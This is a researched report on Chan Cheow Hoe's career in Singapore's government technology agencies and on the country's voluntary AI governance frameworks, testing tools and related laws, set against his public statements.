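# Chan Cheow Hoe on AI in Government and Singapore's National Approach to AI Governance

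## Chan Cheow Hoe's posts and the bodies that govern AI in Singapore

Chan Cheow Hoe was one of the most senior technologists in Singapore's government from 2014 until at least 2023. He came from banking and consulting, helped found the Government Technology Agency (GovTech) in 2016, and in November 2018 became Government Chief Digital Technology Officer (GCDTO), the government's adviser on technology and the head of its technology profession. Over the same years, Singapore settled on governing artificial intelligence through voluntary frameworks, testing tools and existing laws rather than a general AI statute.

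Chan's views matter because he managed the people who built the government's own systems, though none of his posts gave him authority over how companies use AI. A framework can leave each organisation to decide how much checking a system needs before release, but someone in Chan's position has to make that decision and deal with the consequences. Comparing his statements with the national guidance therefore requires knowing which bodies built systems, which wrote the guidance, and where he worked.

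### Chan's career in government

Chan's first public post was Government Chief Information Officer at the Infocomm Development Authority (IDA), which was then responsible for both the technology industry and the government's own computing. The World Economic Forum's *Chan Cheow-Hoe* gives his starting date as 1 April 2014 and his job as overseeing central IT systems and leading work on new digital services for citizens and businesses.

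When Chan took up his post, the government had mostly stopped building its own software. In 2010, about 90 percent of its spending on IT operations went to outside vendors, according to *Creating the Capacity for Digital Government* (Chan and Miller, 2023). An experimental in-house team started that year with about seven people. By the end of 2015 it had more than 100, divided between a product unit and a data science unit. The article grew out of interviews with Chan by Steven Miller, an emeritus professor at Singapore Management University, for a United Nations video series made in close collaboration with GovTech. It is a good source on Chan's view of his agency but a poor one for judging the agency's performance.

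In 2016 the government broke up IDA. As Digital News Asia's *New agency aims to be a ‘govt startup’ for Singapore’s Smart Nation* reported, one part merged with the media regulator, and GovTech took over running the government's technology. The merged body is the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). iTnews Asia's *Chan Cheow Hoe takes up advisory role in EDB* credits Chan and Jacqueline Poh, GovTech's first chief executive, with creating the agency from scattered government technology teams. The launch statement, MDDI's *Newly-launched GovTech to Transform Public Service Delivery with Citizen-centric Digital Services* (2016), names artificial intelligence and machine learning among the technologies GovTech would use. By early 2023 GovTech had around 3,600 staff, about a third of them in product work and core digital technology, and served more than 60 ministries and agencies.

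Sources disagree about when Chan became GCDTO. O'Reilly's *Cheow Hoe Chan*, a book chapter about him, dates his appointment to 2014, but it seems to treat two jobs as one. The date used here is 1 November 2018, from the official notice, MDDI's *Smart Nation and Digital Government Group appoints Government Chief Digital Technology Officer* (2018). His duties were to head the profession of government technology engineers, advise the government, lead the development of digital infrastructure and technical talent, and oversee platforms that agencies could share. He reported to a permanent secretary, the top civil servant in the group, and remained GovTech's deputy chief executive in charge of products. The notice contains nothing about AI policy.

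Chan was never GovTech's chief executive, which makes credit hard to assign. In the 2018 notice, the permanent secretary, Ng Chee Khern, praised Chan for putting in place the building blocks of the Singapore Government Technology Stack, a shared set of software components. MDDI's *Leadership change in GovTech* (2023) credited the outgoing chief executive, Kok Ping Soon, with overseeing the development of the same stack and leading the work on the COVID-19 contact-tracing tools. Both accounts can be true, but a GovTech decision from those years was not necessarily Chan's, and is even less certain to reflect his opinion.

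In early 2023 Chan became a senior adviser to the Economic Development Board (EDB), the agency that promotes foreign investment, to help attract global digital companies and talent to Singapore. He gave up the GovTech deputy post, explaining on LinkedIn that three jobs would leave him no sleep. He remained GCDTO and advised the government on technology, but no longer managed the teams that built its products.

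Goh Wei Boon replaced him as GCDTO at some point after that. Goh became GovTech's chief executive on 1 June 2023, and the notice of his appointment does not mention the GCDTO post. GovTech's *Opening Remarks*, the programme for a 2024 event, lists him only as chief executive, though speaker biographies can omit titles. The speaker list that GovTech (2025) published for its Innovation Day gives him both titles. The handover therefore probably took place between 2023 and that event, but there appears to be no public notice of the exact date. The public record also does not show what Chan has done since he left the post. GovTech's *Our team*, updated on 19 October 2026, does not list him among its board members or executives.

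### Who writes rules for whom

IMDA inherited the private-sector side of the old authority. It both promotes and oversees the digital industry. Asia Tech x Singapore's *Lew Chuen Hong* (2025), a profile of IMDA's chief executive, presents this combination as unusual. The Personal Data Protection Commission, which administers the country's data protection law, is part of IMDA. Most of the AI guidance that companies in Singapore encounter comes from these two bodies. It includes the Model AI Governance Framework (the Model Framework), which is voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy AI, and AI Verify, a voluntary testing framework and software toolkit.

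Different authorities were responsible for the government's own systems. The Smart Nation and Digital Government Office (SNDGO), in the Prime Minister's Office, set digital policy, and GovTech carried it out. Singapore ordinarily divides policy and implementation this way. In *Speech on Public Sector (Governance) Bill*, the minister Ong (2018) described ministries as setting policy direction and statutory boards, public bodies each with its own founding Act, as implementing it.

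In May 2017, SNDGO brought together functions from several departments, and GovTech moved from the communications ministry to the Prime Minister's Office. GovInsider's *Singapore appoints Puthucheary as GovTech Minister, Agency moves to Prime Minister's Office* covered the reorganisation when the government announced it. Two months earlier, the Digital Government Directorate, which worked for the Ministry of Finance, was still developing policy on how agencies share and protect public-sector data, according to GovTech's *Supplementary Information* (2017). The directorate also owned central platforms such as SingPass, the national login.

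SNDGO's policy work and GovTech's engineering were never quite as separate as the organisation chart showed, because GovTech has legal powers over other agencies. The bill that created it, which the opposition Workers' Party (2016) quoted in Parliament, allowed it to issue directives, codes and standards on how the public sector uses technology. To keep systems secure and reliable, GovTech can also monitor agencies' compliance, require remedies and demand information under sections 60 to 63 of the resulting Act, as summarised in Legal Wires' *Government Technology Agency Act 2016*.

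By Chan's account, GovTech also helped write policy. When the agency began, government rules forbade using the commercial cloud for nearly all internal work, apart from some small pilots. GovTech could not build what it wanted under those rules, so it worked with SNDGO on new ones that set out which processes could go onto the cloud and when data had to stay in Singapore. Chan was therefore close to the writing of rules for the state, though he had no part in regulating companies.

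GovTech also doesn't represent the whole government. Its work is civilian, and Chan and Miller note that the ministries of defence, home affairs and health run large technology units of their own. GovTech's habits may therefore be a poor guide to AI in policing or the armed forces.

The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) now does SNDGO's work, and GovTech and IMDA are among its agencies. MDDI's National AI Group carries out the government's AI strategy, including governance frameworks for the public sector, according to the fuller biographies GovTech (2025) published for its Innovation Day. MDDI's permanent secretary, Chng Kai Fong, chairs GovTech's board. Since 1 April 2026 he has also been deputy chairman of EDB, tasked with coordinating Singapore's AI efforts (EDB, *Board changes at the Singapore Economic Development Board*). MDDI is now responsible for both guidance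 for companies and rules for agencies, though the two are still separate.

### Two bodies of data law

Singapore's main privacy statute, the Personal Data Protection Act (PDPA), exempts public agencies from nearly all of its data protection duties. Section 4(1)(c) of the *Personal Data Protection Act 2012* (Singapore Statutes Online, 2012) provides that Parts 3, 4, 5, 6, 6A and 6B impose no obligation on "any public agency". Those Parts contain the duties on collecting, using, disclosing and securing personal data, on giving people access to it, and on reporting breaches. The exemption does not cover the whole Act, so the common claim that the PDPA does not apply to the government is slightly too broad.

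"Public agency" includes every ministry, department and organ of state, and tribunals set up under written law. A statutory body, such as GovTech, counts if the minister has specified it by notice in the Gazette. A private contractor does not become a public agency by working for one. Under section 4(2), a company that processes personal data on a client's behalf under a written contract is exempt from most of the duties, but it must still protect the data, stop keeping it once there is no reason to, and report breaches.

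In February 2019 the opposition MP Sylvia Lim asked whether Parliament should end public agencies' exemption from the PDPA, given the gravity of recent public-sector breaches. The minister replied in MDDI's *MCI's response to PQ on public agencies' exemption from PDPA* (2019) that the public and private sectors use data differently. The government treats personal data as a common resource. For example, an officer at a Social Service Office can use other agencies' records to check quickly whether someone qualifies for financial help, so the applicant has fewer documents to bring. Nobody expects competing companies to pool their records in this way, so each company is responsible for the data it holds.

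That is a decent argument for letting agencies share data but a weaker one for exempting them from the rest, since a statute could permit sharing and still let an outside commission investigate when an agency loses data. The minister responded to that worry by pointing to other existing safeguards: internal Instruction Manuals, which had included data rules since 2001, mandatory audits, secrecy laws and a new statute whose standards were "aligned with the PDPA".

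The new statute was the Public Sector (Governance) Act (PSGA), in force from 1 April 2018. Singapore Statutes Online's *Public Sector (Governance) Act 2018* (2018) states that its purpose is to provide a consistent governance framework across public bodies and support joined-up services. Section 4 allows directions requiring agencies to share information for seven public-interest purposes. Section 7, which The Commonwealth reproduces in a collection of laws, makes the individual official, not the agency, liable for disclosing government-held information if the official knows that a direction does not authorise the disclosure or is reckless about whether one does. The offence carries a fine of up to $5,000, up to two years in prison, or both.

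On 12 January 2026, Parliament passed an amendment that also lets agencies share data with partners outside the public sector. Its start date had not been set when Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Public Sector (Governance) (Amendment) Bill allowing public sector agencies to share data* (2026) described the amendment later that month.

### IM8, the government's internal rulebook

The PSGA is mostly about data and governance in general. The detailed rules for government computer systems are in Instruction Manual 8 (IM8), which GovTech now publishes as the *Instruction Manual for ICT&SS Management* (infocomm technology and smart systems). The manual requires all ministries, organs of state, departments and statutory boards to comply with it and to write its requirements into their tenders, which is how the rules reach private vendors.

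IM8's data rules require agencies to classify their data, collect no more than they need, and guard against the re-identification of people when combining anonymised datasets. Other parts cover the design of public-facing services and how agencies choose, supervise and leave vendors. GovTech trains public officers and internal and external auditors in IM8 through its *IM8 Proficiency Development Programme*.

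IM8 is "binding" only in a qualified sense, because a reform of the manual has tied its controls to the risk of each system. GovTech's *About Control Catalog* separates requirements, which a system should implement, from guidelines, which are best practice to consider. The same control can be a requirement for a low-risk live system and only a guideline for one in a sandbox, an isolated trial environment. The catalogue, last updated on 9 February 2026, includes a set of controls for generative AI.

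Even so, a company that ignores the Model Framework breaks no rule by doing so, whereas an agency that ignores an IM8 requirement disobeys an instruction, and an auditor may catch it. With personal data the positions are nearly reversed, because the company answers to the data protection commission while the agency answers mainly to the rest of the government. Outsiders also have a harder time judging the agency, since anybody can read the Model Framework but GovTech sends officials to their intranets for IM8's full requirements. The government has published some of its rules, including the control catalogue and Smart Nation Singapore's *Government Personal Data Protection Policies* (2020), which set conditions for when an agency may collect, use or disclose personal data.

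### Chan's posts and the national documents

The dates below limit what anyone can infer from Chan's record. The Model Framework and AI Verify appeared while he was helping to run GovTech. The guidance on generative AI and the roll-out of GovTech's generative AI tools, including Pair, the government's assistant for public officers, came after he had left the agency's management. He was still GCDTO for at least part of 2023, so he may have advised on the early tools, but he was no longer in charge of building them.

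- April 2014: Chan becomes Government Chief Information Officer at IDA.
- October 2016: GovTech begins work, with Chan among its founders.
- 1 November 2018: Chan becomes GCDTO and stays on as GovTech's deputy chief executive.
- January 2019: the first edition of the Model Framework appears. A second follows in January 2020.
- May 2022: IMDA and the data protection commission launch AI Verify.
- Early 2023: Chan joins EDB as senior adviser and leaves GovTech's management, but remains GCDTO.
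- 1 June 2023: Goh Wei Boon becomes GovTech's chief executive.
- December 2023: the government publishes its second National AI Strategy (NAIS 2.0).
- 30 May 2024: the Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI appears.
- July 2024: GovTech forms AI Guardian, a division that builds AI safety and security products for the public service.
- 2025: GovTech lists Goh as GCDTO.

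## What Singapore's voluntary AI guidance asks for

Singapore's later AI frameworks build on the Model Framework and are also voluntary. The actions of a company's AI system may still break a law, and if they do, a company that followed the guidance will be better able to explain the precautions it took.

### The Model Framework

The second edition of the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), from the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), is for organisations of any size and sector that deploy AI "at scale". It does not cover a firm whose office software gains an AI feature in a routine update. PDPC wrote it mainly with machine learning in mind and left out legal liability, intellectual property and the effect of AI on jobs.

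The framework's two principles are that decisions made with AI should be explainable, transparent and fair, and that AI systems should be human-centric, putting people's well-being and safety first in design and use. PDPC concedes that nobody can achieve perfect explainability, transparency or fairness, and asks organisations to get as close as they can. Principles this general give little practical guidance, and PDPC did not claim they were new. It wanted to turn existing principles into practices that companies could adopt in four areas: internal governance, the level of human involvement, operations, and communication with the people affected by decisions.

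On internal governance, PDPC suggests that companies make clear who is responsible for what, use their existing risk management, and train the staff who work with AI. One of its examples is Mastercard, which scores each proposed AI project for risk. A council of executives and specialists reviews the high-risk projects, and the rest go ahead without review.

The most specific advice concerns how much a person should have to do with each decision. PDPC distinguishes three arrangements:

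- Human in the loop: the AI system only recommends, and nothing happens until a person acts. A doctor may use AI to suggest diagnoses but makes the final one.
- Human over the loop: the system runs while a person supervises and can take over if something unexpected happens. PDPC compares this to a driver who changes the route that a navigation system has planned.
- Human out of the loop: the system decides and acts, and nobody can override it. Automatic product recommendations work this way.

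To choose between them, an organisation estimates how likely a decision is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be. PDPC sets these estimates out in a two-by-two grid, with severity and probability each rated high or low. Its example is an online shop that wants to recommend food automatically. A bad recommendation does little harm because the customer can decline to buy, so the shop can leave people out of the loop whether mistakes are rare or common. As harm becomes more severe and more likely, a person should be more involved.

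The grid is more a prompt for discussion than a rule. PDPC leaves the definition of harm to each sector, gives no figures for "high" or "low", and does not assign an arrangement to every box. A company therefore has to decide how to handle a harm that is rare but severe. It can also consider whether the harm is reversible and whether human involvement is feasible. In high-speed trading, for example, nobody could approve each order. For safety-critical systems, PDPC advises that a person should be able to take control or the system should allow a safe shutdown.

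A case in PDPC's *Compendium of Use Cases* shows how much room this leaves. DBS, a Singapore bank, built a model to sort the alerts from its money-laundering checks, many of which were false alarms. Nobody at the bank reviews the alerts that the model rates as very likely false, and staff concentrate on the rest. The compendium classes this as human over the loop, but for the alerts nobody reviews it looks a lot like human out of the loop, and missing a money launderer is not obviously a minor harm. DBS's testing is a better reason to trust the arrangement than the label is. The bank tested the model on about 4,500 alerts that it had kept out of the training data, and then ran it alongside the existing system.

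On operations, PDPC recommends that organisations record where their data came from and how they processed it, and check it for possible bias. It also recommends that they consider whether their models are robust and reproducible, concentrating on the features that affect people most. PDPC reserves full algorithm audits for cases where a regulator requests one as part of an investigation.

PDPC thinks consumers should be told that a product uses AI, how its decisions may affect them and whether those decisions are reversible. It lists factors to weigh when deciding whether to let people opt out, including cost and the degree of harm, and suggests another form of recourse where there is no opt-out. If a fully automated decision could materially affect a consumer, PDPC considers it "reasonable" to let a human review it. This is the closest the framework comes to a right of appeal, but consumers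 cannot enforce it.

Organisations that follow the framework must still obey existing law, but PDPC expects it to help them demonstrate accountable data practices, for instance under the Personal Data Protection Act. PDPC also worked with IMDA and the World Economic Forum to produce a guide that companies use to assess themselves.

### AI Verify and the tests for generative AI

AI Verify was an attempt to add evidence to that self-description. Stephenson Harwood's *Launch of a New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a law firm's summary, explains that it gives companies a way to assess a system against internationally recognised governance principles. For the process checks, a company answers questions about how it built and governs the system, and cites supporting documents. For the technical tests, it runs software on the model to measure, for example, whether error rates differ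 between groups of people or how much corrupted inputs change the outputs.

An AI Verify report can show what a company checked and what it found at the time. It cannot show that the system is safe, because a company can have excellent paperwork and a mediocre model, and a model that scores well on one dataset can do worse on the people it is used on. Nor does the report define how large a difference between groups is acceptable.

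Josephine Teo, the minister responsible for digital policy, called AI Verify a "minimum viable product" in June 2023. In *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Asia Tech x Artificial Intelligence*, Teo (2023) announced that the government was making it open source and setting up the AI Verify Foundation to direct its development. The early members included Google, IBM and Microsoft, so companies that sell AI have a say in developing the tools for testing it. Teo also said that more than 50 companies had shown interest in AI Verify, which doesn't mean that they had used it.

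The original toolkit did not cover generative AI, according to *Exploration of AI Evaluation Regimes*, an article from the National University of Singapore's law faculty. IMDA and the Foundation have since filled much of that gap. In October 2023 they published a catalogue of evaluations for large language models, covering robustness, factual accuracy, bias, toxic output and data governance, and they later extended AI Verify's testing framework to generative AI.

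The Singapore government's *NAIS update*, which refreshed the national strategy on 20 May 2026, describes the newer tools. Project Moonshot is open-source software for both benchmarking, in which a tester scores a model on a fixed set of questions, and red teaming, in which people try to make the model misbehave. In the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, independent firms test applications that companies already use or plan to use. By May 2026 the firms had tested 30 applications in 14 sectors. The lessons went into a Starter Kit for testing applications built on language models, which IMDA finalised in 2026.

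The sandbox is the biggest improvement on AI Verify's original design, because someone other than the deployer does the testing. But 30 applications is a small number, and companies that volunteer for outside testing are probably more careful than most. When MP Cai Yinzhou asked how the ministry would audit AI models for compliance with the Model Framework, MDDI (2026) began its reply on 25 February by noting that testing standards were still developing.

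### The Generative AI Framework

Generative AI brought problems that the 2020 framework did not address. AI Verify Foundation's *Generative AI*, a discussion paper of June 2023, described six risks: confident mistakes, leaks of private data, disinformation and cyber-threats, copyright disputes, inherited bias, and the difficulty of giving AI systems the right goals. IMDA and the Foundation responded more fully in 2024 with the *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI*, which is for model developers, companies that build applications, cloud providers, researchers and policymakers. It reads less like a checklist than the Model Framework, and many of its proposals are for things that governments and industry have yet to work out.

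Accountability is the first of its nine dimensions. When a chatbot harms someone, the fault may lie with the company that trained the model, the one that built the application or the one that hosted it. IMDA proposes dividing responsibility in advance according to how much control each has, as cloud providers and their customers already do for security. A company that builds on an open-weights model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, has more control than one that rents access to a closed model, so their responsibilities should differ. IMDA expects model developers to lead this work because they know their models best, but it does not discuss their own interest in how responsibility is divided.

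No such division will cover every case. Some developers already promise to cover customers against copyright claims, and IMDA suggests extending the use of indemnities and insurance. It also recommends considering more flexible laws, citing European efforts to make it easier for people to prove that an AI product harmed them. For the remaining cases, it suggests further study of no-fault insurance, which pays out regardless of who is to blame.

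IMDA wants outside testers to complement developers' own checks, at first using the same benchmarks as the developers. Standards bodies could later set common testing methods, and an accreditation scheme could establish that testers are competent and independent. IMDA acknowledges that benchmarking and red teaming "still fall far short" of a robust assessment of performance and safety, which would limit how much even an accredited tester could help.

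The advice on incident reporting draws on cybersecurity practice. Before an incident, developers should give outside researchers a way to report flaws. For ordinary software, the owner then typically has 90 days to fix a reported flaw and publish it. After an incident, a company should have a process for notifying those concerned, including the public and the government if the case is serious enough. IMDA did not define a severe incident or set a deadline. For comparison, it cites the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents within 15 days of becoming aware of them. Because IMDA's guidance is voluntary, a company in Singapore that keeps an AI failure quiet breaks the law only if another rule applies, such as the duty to report data breaches.

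Content provenance is information about where content came from. A digital watermark hides a signal in an image or recording, while cryptographic provenance keeps a protected record of its origin and edits. In 2024, only the company that had inserted a watermark could read it, and people could strip provenance details from a file. Forgers could also use both tools to make fakes look authentic. In its voluntary framework, IMDA recommends working with publishers and platforms to display provenance information, and agreeing on which kinds of edit need a label. It also expects that technical solutions will probably need to be backed by enforcement.

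The other five dimensions get less detailed treatment:

- Data: policymakers should clarify how privacy law applies to training data and bring the parties to copyright disputes together. IMDA does not take a side on copyright.
- Trusted development and deployment: developers should disclose training data sources, test results and known risks, much as food companies label ingredients. Governments may need to see more when a model poses high risks.
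- Security: developers should adapt existing methods to new attacks, for example by filtering unsafe prompts.
- Safety and alignment research: countries should cooperate so that the ability to control AI keeps up with what it can do.
- AI for the public good: governments should widen access, support adoption in public services, retrain workers and limit the environmental cost.

### The framework for AI agents

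AI agents carry out tasks for a user, such as changing a customer database or making a payment, so a mistake can do damage before anyone has read the output. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced guidance for organisations that build or buy agents. IMDA advises these organisations to choose suitable tasks and limit an agent's powers at the outset, and to decide when a person must approve its actions. It also advises them to test agents, restrict them to approved services, and inform and train the people who use them.

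IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regular audits of whether that oversight still works. The audits address automation bias, a problem the 2020 definitions did not cover. A person assigned to approve a system's actions can approve all of them without checking, especially when the system has a long record of being right. This tendency gets worse as agents improve.

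IMDA revised the framework on 20 May 2026, four months after its launch. The revision added best practices and case studies on multi-agent systems, third-party agents and automation bias, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA Updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Compliance remains voluntary, but organisations are legally accountable for what their agents do, as Bird & Bird's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* notes.

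### The national strategy

Unlike the frameworks, the *Singapore National AI Strategy 2.0* (NAIS 2.0, 2023) consists mainly of the Singapore government's commitments about its own work. Its broad aim is to use AI for the public good, and its two goals are to excel in selected fields and to enable people and businesses to use AI with confidence. It contains 15 actions for the following three to five years, and the consequences for the government of neglecting one are political.

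Action 3 concerns the public service. Agencies in fields such as healthcare and education are to write their own AI strategies, and those that lead functions such as finance and human resources are to find work that AI can improve. The centre will help with money, computing power, data sharing and "facilitative policy guidelines", and officers will get training. This part of the strategy emphasises adoption and has little on what an agency should check before it relies on a system. The 2026 update promises refreshed guidance on generative AI for public officers, with stronger expectations on data security, accountability and oversight where the risks are higher. These expectations are in addition to the requirements of IM8. The update also sets the government the goal of being an example of responsible use.

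The actions on a trusted environment apply more widely. Under Action 13, the government promised to keep the Model Framework and AI Verify up to date, fit its interventions to the risks of each sector, and give regulators a common platform for coordinating. It also said it would consider changes to broader standards and laws. Under Action 14, it promised better security advice for anyone who runs an AI system, followed by technical standards. The frameworks for generative AI and agents are evidence that the government kept its promise to update its guidance.

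### Guidance or a statute

The government's main argument for guidance, made in NAIS 2.0, is that AI will keep changing and nobody can foresee all the risks, so the government should leave room for experiments while keeping safeguards in place. The 2026 update adds that the government has found it useful to test its assumptions through voluntary frameworks first. The record gives some support to this approach, since a statute that copied the 2020 framework would have offered little on chatbots and nothing specific on agents that make payments.

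MDDI (2025) told the MP Andre Low on 14 October 2025 that existing laws on data protection, workplace fairness and broadcasting already covered many AI risks. In her 2023 speech, Teo argued that safety need not hold back innovation. She compared AI safeguards to brakes, speed limits and seatbelts, which give road users confidence. The comparison is awkward for a voluntary system because speed limits are compulsory.

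Members of Parliament have argued against guidance mostly by asking questions, so their own positions may be milder or stronger than the wording suggests. Sylvia Lim asked what would turn the framework for agents into enforceable standards in high-risk sectors. In its reply of 6 May 2026, MDDI (2026) restated the advice on human approval and transparency and said that it would keep monitoring how sectors used agents, but it did not say what would trigger enforceable standards. This weakens the argument for starting with guidance, because a trial period needs some idea of what would count as failure. The ministry's replies that May and July also gave no figures on how many companies follow the frameworks.

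Cai Yinzhou noted that a language model can produce a harmful answer even after its developer has taken reasonable precautions. He asked whether the ministry was considering strict liability, under which a company pays for harm without anyone having to prove that it was careless. MDDI (2026) answered on 7 May that the courts could apply existing principles of tort and contract. But a negligence claim ordinarily requires showing a lack of reasonable care, and the developer in Cai's example may have taken reasonable care. Contract law is also limited, because a contract generally helps only the parties to it. The ministry said that it shared his concerns and was still studying whether new legal measures were needed.

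The ministry gave its fullest statement of the current position on 7 July 2026, in response to Alex Yeo's questions about which risks would justify regulation and whether it would require human oversight of fully automated decisions that materially affect people. MDDI (2026) named three considerations: how people use the technology, what harm it may cause, and whether existing measures deal with that harm. These are sensible, but they are not thresholds, so a company could not use them to predict when a rule was coming. The ministry made no commitment on human oversight. It noted that employers using AI would still have to meet the fairness requirements of the upcoming Workplace Fairness Act, which is a different protection from having a person review the decision.

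The same reply shows why Singapore only partly fits the label "lighter-touch", which the 2026 update uses for countries between European regulation and American deregulation. The police can use the Online Criminal Harms Act against scams that rely on AI. Parliament has also legislated against the misuse of digitally generated or manipulated content of candidates during elections, so a deepfake of a candidate can fall under binding law even though labelling AI content in general is a matter of good practice. Regulators in finance and healthcare have worked on sector guidelines, which the ministry said "may not be for compliance at the outset" but can inform later policy.

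A general AI law remains possible but does not look imminent. *Singapore's Twin Engine Approach to AI Regulation*, a newspaper commentary, reports Teo as saying that there are no immediate plans for one. The May 2026 update commits the government to "assessing the need for horizontal AI legislation", meaning law that applies across sectors. In September, Cassandra Lee asked about compulsory disclosures for sensitive uses of AI, such as those involving children or healthcare. In reply, MDDI (2026) described IMDA's new transparency guidelines for chatbots as a voluntary baseline and referred her to the considerations it had given Yeo.

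## What Chan argued about trust, speed and control

Chan's public statements are mostly about rebuilding the government's software teams and why government IT projects fail. Very few mention AI. The national frameworks were meant to get organisations to work out how an AI system might hurt someone. Anyone putting AI into a public service has to deal with that risk as well as the risk that the project fails, so Chan's views are still relevant, though he rarely drew the connection himself.

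### What he said about AI

Chan made his clearest remark on AI on 31 May 2023 at Google Cloud's summit in Singapore. According to ZDNET's *Singapore puts AI on the cloud to boost public sector deployment*, he named cloud computing and generative AI as the technological shifts that mattered most. The government launched an AI cloud cluster with Google Cloud that same day, so the event was a poor occasion for discussing risks at length.

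An earlier interview with OpenGov Asia, published after the government launched its National AI Programme in Government in November 2021, has much more on the subject. It presents AI as the next frontier for digital government and puts planned public-sector spending on AI at over S$500 million for the 2021 financial year. Its examples include software that transcribes parliamentary speeches and cameras that detect drowning in public pools. It also covers the Model Framework, which officials were adapting for use in government, and a testing framework that IMDA was developing, presumably the future AI Verify. But nearly all of this is in the reporter's voice and reads like a departmental briefing. The reporter attributes to Chan only the view that Singapore had made some progress with its AI projects and had more to do.

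In EY's podcast *Start small, act fast and think big to digitally transform government* (November 2021), Benjamin Chiang, a partner at the consultancy, called AI the next frontier. Chan, also a guest, spoke about technology and data. EY's written summary lists AI and big data among the episode's lessons without attributing the point to either man, so readers could easily credit Chan with more than he said.

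Chan appears not to have commented publicly on algorithmic bias, the merits of the Model Framework or AI Verify, or risks from advanced AI. His article on open-source government software, UNDP's *Why Singapore is building digital public goods* (2022), mentions AI only in a definition. GovTech's *8 insights from Singapore’s Government Chief Digital Techology Officer*, an account of a course he taught in April 2018, gives police use of facial recognition as an example of work for small companies but does not discuss errors or bias.

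By contrast, *Singapore's Approach to AI Governance* (Yeong, 2022) listed unintended discrimination, harm from AI that doesn't work as it should, and people's need for review or compensation. Yeong Zee Kin was responsible for these subjects as a deputy commissioner at the data protection commission. Chan was not, so his silence on them doesn't show whether he thought they were important.

### Trust

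Speaking about technology in general at the Google summit, Chan said that people cared more about trust and safety than they had a couple of years earlier. They had also lost all patience with downtime, and an app that failed for an hour would make headlines. He said the government therefore had to safeguard citizens and make sure its systems were trusted, or nobody would want to use them.

Officials working on AI policy agreed. In an interview with the German political foundation KAS, Yeong described Singapore's approach to AI governance as one that "facilitates innovation and builds public trust". Few, if any, officials would oppose public trust, so the agreement is not very informative.

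A point Chan often made also creates a problem for his version. In a June 2016 opinion piece for Malay Mail, he wrote that people use commercial services because they want to and government services "because they have to". He repeated this at a London conference, according to *The future of citizenship is digital, says Singapore’s CIO* (Aldane, 2018), and the point appears again in *How the Singaporean government is making digital transformation work* (CIO Australia, 2019) and the EY podcast. People will use a government system they distrust when they have no alternative, as when registering a birth, so high usage is poor evidence of trust.

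Singpass, the national login, shows why trust is hard to measure. OpenGov Asia reported that almost 97 percent of citizens and permanent residents aged 15 and over had an account, but many may have signed up because living in Singapore without one would be inconvenient. The same article cites a 2020 survey in which 85 percent of citizens were very or extremely satisfied with the government's digital services. This is better evidence of trust, though people can be satisfied with a service and still worry about where their data goes.

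Chan thought the government owed citizens a pleasant experience because they had no choice about using its services. On the podcast he quoted a senior minister's rule that the government should use technology to do things for people and not to them. He acknowledged that most people feared the government would use technology against them, and he proposed to respond with empathy and better service.

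That helps someone frustrated by having to visit ten agencies, but it helps less when an automated system wrongly refuses someone a benefit and they need an explanation and a person to reconsider the case. The Model Framework at least suggests human review to companies, but Chan's published remarks contain no equivalent suggestion.

He also wanted the government to offer some services before anyone asked for them. In GovInsider's *Singapore's Permanent Revolution*, an interview from about two years after he joined the government, he imagined a phone notification about an unpaid $62 fine, with a single button to authorise payment. By 2018 he was describing an app that would direct parents to the baby bonus and the vaccination schedule once a birth was registered. Use of services like these is even weaker evidence of trust, because the government contacts people first.

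### Speed

Chan also made his strongest comments on speed at the Google summit. Lim reported in *SNDGO and Google Cloud to accelerate AI adoption in public sector* that Chan said the government recognised slow adoption of technology would set it back by a decade. According to ZDNET, he added that policies needed to catch up, and that without progressive policies, the best people and an end to legacy systems, any step forward could mean two steps back.

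Chan was referring to cloud policies here, not calling for looser AI rules. To catch up, GovTech and SNDGO had replaced the old near-ban on commercial cloud services with more detailed rules that allowed their use under certain conditions. By the time of the summit, agencies had moved 66 percent of eligible systems to the commercial cloud. Chan also said that industry and regulators had to work together, which is close to how IMDA developed its AI guidance.

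Officials at the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, emphasized other issues. At the same summit, its technology head, Vincent Loy, raised concerns about data privacy and sovereignty. That November, its chief fintech officer, Sopnendu Mohanty, said that Singapore wanted to play a "long game" in AI, according to The Star's *Singapore wants to play ‘long game’ in AI space, official says* (2023). He had learned from digital currencies that rushing attracts bad actors.

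Much of the difference probably comes from their jobs. A financial regulator sees what happens when other people move too fast, while Chan told EY he had spent his first year in government "fighting fires" in old systems and failing projects.

He was also more cautious about technology than his slogans suggest. In the 2016 article he wrote that GovTech could not afford "unrealistic risks with bleeding edge innovation" and should find new uses for proven tools. His example was Ask Jamie, a virtual assistant for government websites. Officials considered complex cognitive computing but chose a cheap system that matched visitors' questions to common ones. GovTech built it with a small company in four months. Seven years later he was promoting generative AI, which was still largely unproven. He may have changed his mind about new technology or expected agencies to test it cautiously.

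### Small trials

In AWS's *Bypassing Bureaucracy to Innovate Through Digital Transformation*, an undated interview, Chan said his mantra was "Think big, start small, but move really fast." GovTech has described its own philosophy in nearly the same words. His reason was that when a project costs hundreds of millions of dollars, its failure is public and embarrassing, so officials hand the responsibility to a vendor and hope it succeeds. By the time the system arrives, they may have moved to another post.

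*Creating the Capacity for Digital Government* describes GovTech's alternative, a scheme called Whitespace. Anyone in the agency could take an idea to senior management. An approved team typically got three months and up to S$50,000 to build a working prototype. If the prototype met a real need and was technically feasible, the team got another six months and S$100,000 to develop it further. If it wasn't working, Chan told AWS, "we kill it", and the team had to review what it had learned.

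Chan said that 30 to 50 projects would be cut to 10 or 15. Each remaining team then had to find an agency willing to adopt its product, preferably one that would share the cost. He thought most hackathon projects failed at this stage.

The scheme is a good way to limit financial waste. Fifty first-round trials would cost at most S$2.5 million, while individual government projects costing more than $50 million had failed before Chan's reforms.

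His favourite example of starting small was myResponder, an app that alerts trained volunteers when someone nearby has a heart attack. The civil defence force had wanted help getting ambulances to patients within ten minutes. GovTech's analysts found this impossible in rush-hour traffic, and a junior engineer suggested sending volunteers first. Three people built the app in about four months.

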